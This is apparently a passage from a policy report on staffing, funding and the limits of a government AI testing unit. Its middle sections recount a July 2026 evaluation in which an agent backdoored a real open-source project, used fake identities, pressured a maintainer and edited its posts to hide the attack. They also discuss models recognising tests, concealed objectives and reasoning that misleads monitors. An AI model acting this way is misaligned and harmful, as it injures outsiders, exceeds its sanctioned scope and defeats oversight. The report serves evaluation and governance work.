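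The Federation's blueprint lists shares of staff instead of job titles, with 40 to 60 per cent doing technical research, including evaluations, and 25 to 35 per cent doing security work such as red-teaming. Smaller groups would handle policy and support. Neither plan sets aside posts for auditing developers' security or their compliance with their own policies, so both underestimate the cost of a unit that also does these audits. A dozen resident inspectors, two for each company in the White House accord, would add about $4 million a year at Egan and colleagues' rate of $342,000 per employee.

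### Pay and ways around it

NIST's budget request for 2025 put the salary for its best-paid AI evaluation job at $164,000. In November 2025, OpenAI was offering $200,000 to $370,000 plus shares for similar work. People who can design a unit's tests can also earn more by training models, so the unit competes with every part of the industry for them. Egan and colleagues assume an average salary of $190,000, which is close to the top of the normal federal scale but still below OpenAI's minimum.

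American agencies can avoid some of the normal hiring rules. "Direct hire" lets them skip much of the usual competition for a post, and the "excepted service" lets them set their own hiring rules. The Federation also suggests retention bonuses and the separate pay scales for senior scientists. Obernolte's bill would limit how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire. He offered an amendment to remove the limit, then withdrew it, conceding that nobody yet knew the right number. The limit makes little sense, because the center's budget already restricts how many people it can pay.

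UK AISI adds a technical allowance to its salaries. In 2025 it advertised research jobs at up to about £145,000, roughly half of which was the allowance. That is only around the bottom of OpenAI's range, but the institute reports more than 100 technical staff, so a unit can recruit without matching industry pay. People also join to work on models before release and on problems that companies can't legally study.

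Secondments, in which another employer lends staff, give a unit skills it needs only occasionally. Under American law, universities and federally funded research centers can lend people to an agency for up to two years, extendable by two more. A research center can also do the work itself and pay its staff outside the civil service scale. Egan and colleagues note that the Commerce Department already uses one, run by the non-profit MITRE, for its cybersecurity center. They also warn that outside staff should add to the government's own experts, not replace them, because the government has to limit how much classified work it gives to outsiders.

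Borrowing staff from AI developers is riskier. An engineer on secondment from Google would know how frontier models work, but would also see unreleased models from Google's rivals before returning to Google. The engineer could safely help build general testing tools or teach a course, without access to any company's results.

### Moving between the unit and the companies

New recruits should sell their shares in AI developers, or at least in any developer whose models they will test, and should not work on their former employer's models for a year. American law already forbids federal employees to work on matters that affect their own investments. There are about six leading developers, so a recruit from one could still test models from the others.

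People leaving the unit are a harder problem. American law permanently bars former officials from representing a company before the government on a specific case they handled, but it generally lets them take a job at that company. A tester who had spent a year attacking OpenAI's safeguards could join Anthropic knowing where those safeguards were weak and what OpenAI planned to release next. Confidentiality rules forbid passing this information on, but it is hard to prove that a former tester used it.

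A paid six-month break before testers join AI companies would help, because much of what they know about a particular model goes out of date in that time. If 15 people left a 100-person unit for AI companies each year, paying each of them for six months at $342,000 a year would cost about $2.6 million, or 4 per cent of Egan and colleagues' budget. A two-year ban would protect more secrets but deter many of the best applicants, who would give up industry pay while at the unit and for two years afterwards.

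### What different budgets buy

| Body or proposal | Money a year | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, 2026 appropriation | Up to $10 million | Enough for about 29 people and nothing else |
| Obernolte's bill, 2027–2032 | $20 million | Enough for about 58 people and nothing else |
| CAISI, president's request for 2027 | $28 million | Enough for about 80 people and nothing else |
| Egan and colleagues, 2025 | $59.2 million | 100 |
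| UK AISI | £66 million (about $88 million) | More than 100 technical staff |
| Federation of American Scientists, 2025 | $67–155 million, after $155–275 million to set up | 80–150 technical staff |

The first three staff figures are estimates that divide the budget by $342,000, which is Egan and colleagues' figure for a $190,000 salary plus 80 per cent for benefits and overheads. NIST's budget documents give CAISI's funding but no headcount. Since the center must also pay for computing and contracts, its own budget can probably support well under 29 staff, and even 29 would be less than a third of UK AISI's technical staff.

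CAISI had $10 million in mid-2025, and its appropriation has not risen since. The agreement behind the 2026 spending law, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, allows "up to" $10 million for the center out of at least $55 million for NIST's AI work, so the center could receive less. The documents also gave $10 million for 2024, although Egan and colleagues think the center's actual funding that year may have been nearer $6 million. The government's technology fund granted it another $10 million in 2024, but agencies usually have to repay such grants within five years.

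*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the center's current funding slightly higher, at $11 million, and shows that the administration wants to raise it to $28 million in 2027. The same request would cut the laboratory programmes of NIST, which houses CAISI, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. The increase was not yet law when the financial year began on 1 October, and the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still working from a draft bill dated 12 November.

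Obernolte's bill would authorise $20 million a year, less than the administration has asked for, and Congress would still have to provide the money each year. Obernolte called $20 million insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment so that the bill could advance while the sponsors worked out a better figure. The House Science Committee did, however, expand the center's work by accepting an amendment that would have it assess trends in AI systems that carry out AI research on their own.

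Britain's spending suggests that the Federation's estimate is realistic. UK AISI spends up to about $880,000 per member of technical staff, counting the cost of support staff, computing and research grants. The Federation's figures come to between $840,000 and $1.03 million. Egan and colleagues' total is lower, at $592,000 per employee, partly because it is divided among all employees rather than only technical ones, and partly because it includes just $5 million for computing.

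The Federation suggests that if Congress does not provide enough money, a NIST foundation could raise more and partnerships with technology companies could cover some costs. Taking donations from companies would be a mistake, because a donor can stop giving after a bad result. A compulsory levy would avoid this problem and could also pay for private audits.

### The secure cluster

Most of the Federation's set-up cost is for a secure site for testing models whose weights the unit holds. The blueprint calls for a cluster of 128 to 512 advanced processors, compared with the 16,000 Meta used to train Llama 3.1 in 2024. If each processor cost $50,000, 512 would cost about $26 million. The rest would pay for protection against foreign intelligence services, including a building cut off from outside networks. Setting up the center would cost $155 million to $275 million, roughly two to three times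 what NIST has requested to run and repair all its buildings in 2027.

The lower end of the range now looks too small. One part of OpenAI's automated search for ways around Astra's safeguards used at least 200,000 GPU-hours. Running nothing else, a cluster of 128 similar GPUs would need 65 days to do the same work, which is longer than the 30 days the executive order allows. A cluster of 512 would need 16 days.

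Security is the bigger obstacle. The blueprint calls for the site to meet SL5, the top level on RAND's scale, and to reach full capacity by early 2027. But construction would start only 12 to 18 months into the programme, which leaves almost no time to build. The people drafting a standard for SL5 do not expect developers to reach it before 2028. The Federation acknowledges that without a secure enough cluster, the center could not safely hold a model's weights, which would severely limit its tests.

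A new unit should therefore hire people first. Good testers without a cluster can work through a developer's interface or on the developer's own machines, and the Federation suggests using the Energy Department's classified computers in the meantime. The unit could use an ordinary secure cluster for open-weight models, since their weights are already public. It should still order the high-security site early, and keep closed models' weights off its own machines until outside experts have tried to break in and failed.

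## What can testing and audits fail to catch?

A dangerous model can pass every test that a skilled, well-funded unit runs. It may hide its harmful tendencies, or behave better because it recognises the test. A model may change after testing, or never reach the unit. Testing can also put people at risk, as UK AISI found in July 2026.

### Hidden tendencies

Behavioural tests cannot distinguish a model that conceals a hidden objective in every test from one that has no such objective, because both give testers the same answers. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) base their criticism of current AI governance on this point in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. They accept that behavioural tests, including red-teaming, can measure a model's bias or establish that it has a particular ability, but deny that such tests can establish that a model has no hidden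 objectives or will not deceive people.

The argument holds in full only if the model conceals the tendency perfectly. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that a model has a hidden tendency, and that the tests would expose it half the time. A clean result then lowers the chance to 1 in 19. If the model can hide the tendency from every test, the chance stays at 1 in 10 no matter how many tests it passes.

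So far, models have not hidden that well. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes two kinds of sabotage test that UK AISI ran on Mythos Preview. When testers gave it research work, it did not sabotage anything. When they started it partway through an act of sabotage, it continued twice as often as its predecessors and often tried to disguise this. Varying the tests exposed a problem without anyone looking inside the model, but nobody knows how many other variations would expose other problems.

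Seth and Sankarapu want testers to look inside as well. Their proposed pilot combines three methods:

- A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity and predicts, for example, whether it has recognised a request as dangerous.
- *Activation patching* changes parts of that activity to find out which parts the model's refusals depend on.
- A comparison of the model before and after safety training shows whether the training produced the mechanism.

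An independent verifier would repeat all three on secure hardware, against thresholds set in advance, and publish the outcome even if the check failed.

In experiments, one set of probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. But if only one response in 1,000 is deceptive, a probe with that error rate would flag about 11 responses in every 1,000, about ten of them honest. A unit could use it to choose transcripts for people to read, but not as proof that a model is deceptive.

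Scale also limits the pilot. Seth and Sankarapu consider the simpler checks feasible today for models of 7 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), but not the full set for the largest models. They also concede that a developer could train a model to satisfy the probe without making it safer. Requiring three methods to agree makes this harder, but a developer could still succeed if one trick fools all three.

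Their claim about what governance "demands" is weaker than their claim about tests. They examined 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks but checked only four against the primary text, and they acknowledge that a company can often comply by filing its own documents. The law seldom requires proof that is impossible to provide, and the greater danger is that ministers and customers treat compliance as that proof.

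A unit can also rely less on knowing whether an agent has hidden objectives. If the agent cannot reach the payment system, those objectives matter less to the people who receive payments. Seth and Sankarapu correctly reply that such controls are a separate matter from whether the model is safe, but a hospital deciding what an agent may do usually needs to know about the controls more than about the model's safety.

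### The July 2026 test that reached real people

UK AISI ran the evaluation from 25 to 28 July to compare a new simulated network with an existing one. Seven models made 122 attempts in all to break in and retrieve a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the testers had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. The instructions did not rule out contacting outsiders or deceiving them. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its intended scope.

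Anthropic's Mythos 5 could not find a way into the simulated network, so it searched GitHub, a public site where developers share code, for names from the exercise. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* reports that the model found a project whose name happened to contain a keyword from the test. Activity around that project led it to a second developer, whose email address shared a term with the simulated network's records. Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that both developers were part of the exercise.

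Mythos 5 then hid malicious code in what looked like a routine bug fix and submitted it to the project. It invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept the code, and tried to persuade other people, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious files. When someone challenged the submission in public, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the attempt lasted 34 hours.

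The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public suspected it was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment. UK AISI noticed on 28 July, when its security monitoring picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour. The institute has found no evidence of real-world harm, but admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

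Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them, in one of its 35 runs, and Mythos 5 took the other 17. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs were affected, or about one in five. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

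The conditions clearly encouraged this behaviour, and AISI accepts that its own choices partly enabled it. But the conditions do not fully explain it, because in some runs the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended and still targeted outsiders.

#### What the replay found

Mythos 5 had described its targets as simulated. To find out whether better evidence that they were real would have stopped it, UK AISI replayed the episode on an internet simulated with Petri, the tool it also used to test GPT-6 Astra. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) summarised the model's work up to just before it submitted the code. They then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and let the model continue from that summary.

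With all 16 additions, Mythos 5 attacked in every run. But when the researchers separately asked it about the situation, about four additions were enough for it to say more than half the time that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Even after they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. A test that only asks a model what it would do can therefore give a badly misleading answer.

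Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", reaching conclusions that let it continue the task instead of weighing the evidence. For example, it inferred that the project's maintainer was an AI agent from a settings file for an AI coding assistant, although many human developers use such assistants. This kind of reasoning can also mislead a program that monitors the model's reasoning, because each step comes with an apparently innocent explanation.

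The replay began after the attack was under way, so it is better evidence that Mythos 5 will continue an attack than that it will readily start one. Operators would also normally put a ban in their instructions, where a model might follow it more reliably than in a summary of earlier work.

Anthropic published its own analysis on the same day as UK AISI's. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) quotes the company calling the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". UK AISI had designed the test and Anthropic had built the model, so each had something to defend, and they were right to ask METR for an independent review.

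#### The changes of October 2026

UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. By 1 October it was ready to resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). With help from the National Cyber Security Centre, it had tightened control over internet access, started monitoring tests as they run, and reviewed how it designs them. Under plans it announced in August, testers have to justify giving an agent internet access, and extra checks confirm that a task can be solved by the intended route.

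The monitoring would probably have made the most difference in July, because it could have flagged the first fake account instead of the later traffic. Keeping agents off the open internet is safer still but somewhat less realistic, as with the simulations of GPT-6 Astra.

### Models that recognise a test

Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack, but it raised the possibility of an alignment test in its reasoning more often than earlier Claude models did. Models that raised this possibility generally did not attack.

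XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about why the newer models behaved better. Better training, awareness of the test, or both may explain the improvement. Comparing runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't won't settle the question, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

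The obvious remedy is more realistic tests, but they are hard to build. In April 2026 AISI reported that it had run an open-source agent in a sealed test environment and taken precautions to hide where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Test awareness can also make behaviour worse. Mythos 5 treated real people as if they were part of an exercise, and during ordinary use some models state that they are in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that its surroundings are simulated. This will produce some false alarms, but ignoring such behaviour would have excused the July attack. Good behaviour by a model that has recognised the test deserves less weight. Records of real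 use are a useful check on it because they show what the model does when the consequences are real, whatever it believes about its surroundings.

### What happens outside the test

Testing before release made most sense when a model could do little harm until the public had it. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge during development, and the attack on Hugging Face was an example. A unit can respond by testing models before a company's own staff use them, and by testing the systems meant to catch misbehaviour inside the company. UK AISI has begun testing frontier developers' internal monitors by attacking them, though only with the companies' agreement.

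A released model also faces attacks that did not exist when the unit tested it. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks (prompts that work across many forbidden requests) against the best-defended systems.

Businesses connect AI models to their own software. A test of a chatbot that answers questions about medicines gives little information about a version that can also order them. Each change of tools or permissions requires a new test, and no unit could run them all. US agencies alone list far more uses of AI than the number of evaluations CAISI has completed. Organisations that deploy models therefore have to test their own products, and the unit can check a sample.

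Audits of past records can also miss incidents. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which it thought its models might have reached the internet, and found the three cases of unauthorised access that it first reported. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) discloses that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January. Staff found the set in August while gathering material for METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

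The second search was far more thorough and is fairly reassuring, but it relied on a Claude model to judge the conduct of other Claude models. An outside auditor could have people read a random sample of the transcripts that the judging model cleared, to estimate how many cases it missed.

### Foreign and downloadable models

A national unit can test a foreign model, but it usually cannot make the developer change it. Once the weights are public, even the developer cannot control the copies.

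Three estimates from 2026 suggest that open-weight models match the abilities of closed models within about three to seven months. For hacking, Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in "Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber" (October 2026), close to UK AISI's estimate of four to seven. Sebastian Raschka's "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026) used general benchmark scores and found a gap of about three months for the best Chinese model and six for the best American one. All three estimates compare open models with closed models that are already public, so open models are probably further behind the models developers keep for internal use.

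Tests of domestic closed models are more useful than they first appear because downloadable models lag behind closed ones. When a test finds a hacking ability in a closed model, defenders have a few months to prepare before a downloadable model has it. That is plenty of time for most ordinary internet-facing flaws, which British public bodies now fix within weeks, but not for a department that needs to replace an old system and has no budget for the work.

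Units can also test open models after release, as the British and American institutes jointly did for Kimi K3. By then the model cannot be withdrawn, but defenders can learn from the test whether it has the ability they expected. Agreements to share findings, like the one UK AISI signed with Australia's institute in May 2026, spread the warning further but give neither country power over a developer in a third country.

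### Testing that falls behind

The length of the tasks AI models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, according to METR's "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" (November 2026). METR measures length by the time a skilled person would need, and counts a model as able to complete tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time. Most of the tasks involve software. On this trend, the length grows by about 20 per cent during a 30-day government review and 32-fold over 18 months.

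The best public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours. If the trend held for another 18 months, which it may not, they would manage tasks of about 860 hours, or five months of full-time work. AISI measures hacking tasks separately and has found that the length of those models can manage is doubling faster over time.

A 32-fold increase in the length of tasks a model can work on does not make it 32 times as dangerous. Task length does not show whether the model would attack anyone, how well its safeguards work or what its users want. Some dangers depend on one difficult step, such as growing a virus in a laboratory, and a model that can write software for five months may still be unable to help with that step. But danger can rise suddenly when a model becomes able to complete the last missing step of an attack, even if its general ability has grown only slightly.

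A 20 per cent change during a 30-day review is smaller than the effect of many choices testers make, so the pace of change is a poor argument against such a review. It is a much better argument against laws that delay most of their measures for 18 months, as the draft SAFE AI Act does.

Longer tasks are also harder to test. To time a person on an 860-hour task, a unit would have to pay an expert for about five months. By then, the length of the tasks AI systems can complete would have more than doubled. Testers will increasingly have to rely on estimates, or on shorter tasks that stand in for parts of longer ones.

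Outdated safety assumptions may be the most immediate problem. UK AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits it did not revisit the decision quickly enough. METR's trend implies that when a year-old decision was made, models could manage tasks only a tenth as long as they can now. A unit should give each such decision a review date, preferably a few months away, and name the person who must decide again.

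### How to word a pass

A model can do better in alignment tests than its predecessors and still pose more risk. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Both can be true because people give a more capable model harder work and more freedom. If a new model misbehaves half as often per task but a company gives it ten times as many tasks, the number of incidents rises fivefold.

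Officials, customers and journalists may take "tested by the government" to mean "approved by the government". The unit should therefore state the main limits of a finding in the same sentence as the finding or the next one, where people writing press releases are less likely to drop them.

| What a reader may conclude | Wording that the evidence could support |
|---|---|
| The model does not attack outsiders | "With an explicit ban on internet use, the model attacked in two of 500 simulated runs. It often considered that it might be in a simulation." |
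| The safeguards work | "This version resisted the listed methods in October. We have not tested methods that appeared later." |
| The model has no hidden objectives | "We looked for sabotage in these situations and found none. Our methods could miss a tendency that the model conceals." |
| The company is secure | "We checked these systems on these dates. We did not examine contractors' platforms or models in internal use." |

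Too many caveats can make a finding useless. A hospital manager who reads only that no test can prove safety learns nothing about whether to buy the product. The unit should also state which uses the evidence supports, such as drafting letters that a person will check, and which it does not, such as changing prescriptions without approval.

Developers have a reason to quote only the favourable parts of a report. A testing agreement can require a company that publicly mentions the unit's work to publish the unit's own summary in full. The unit should publish that summary whether the model did well or badly.
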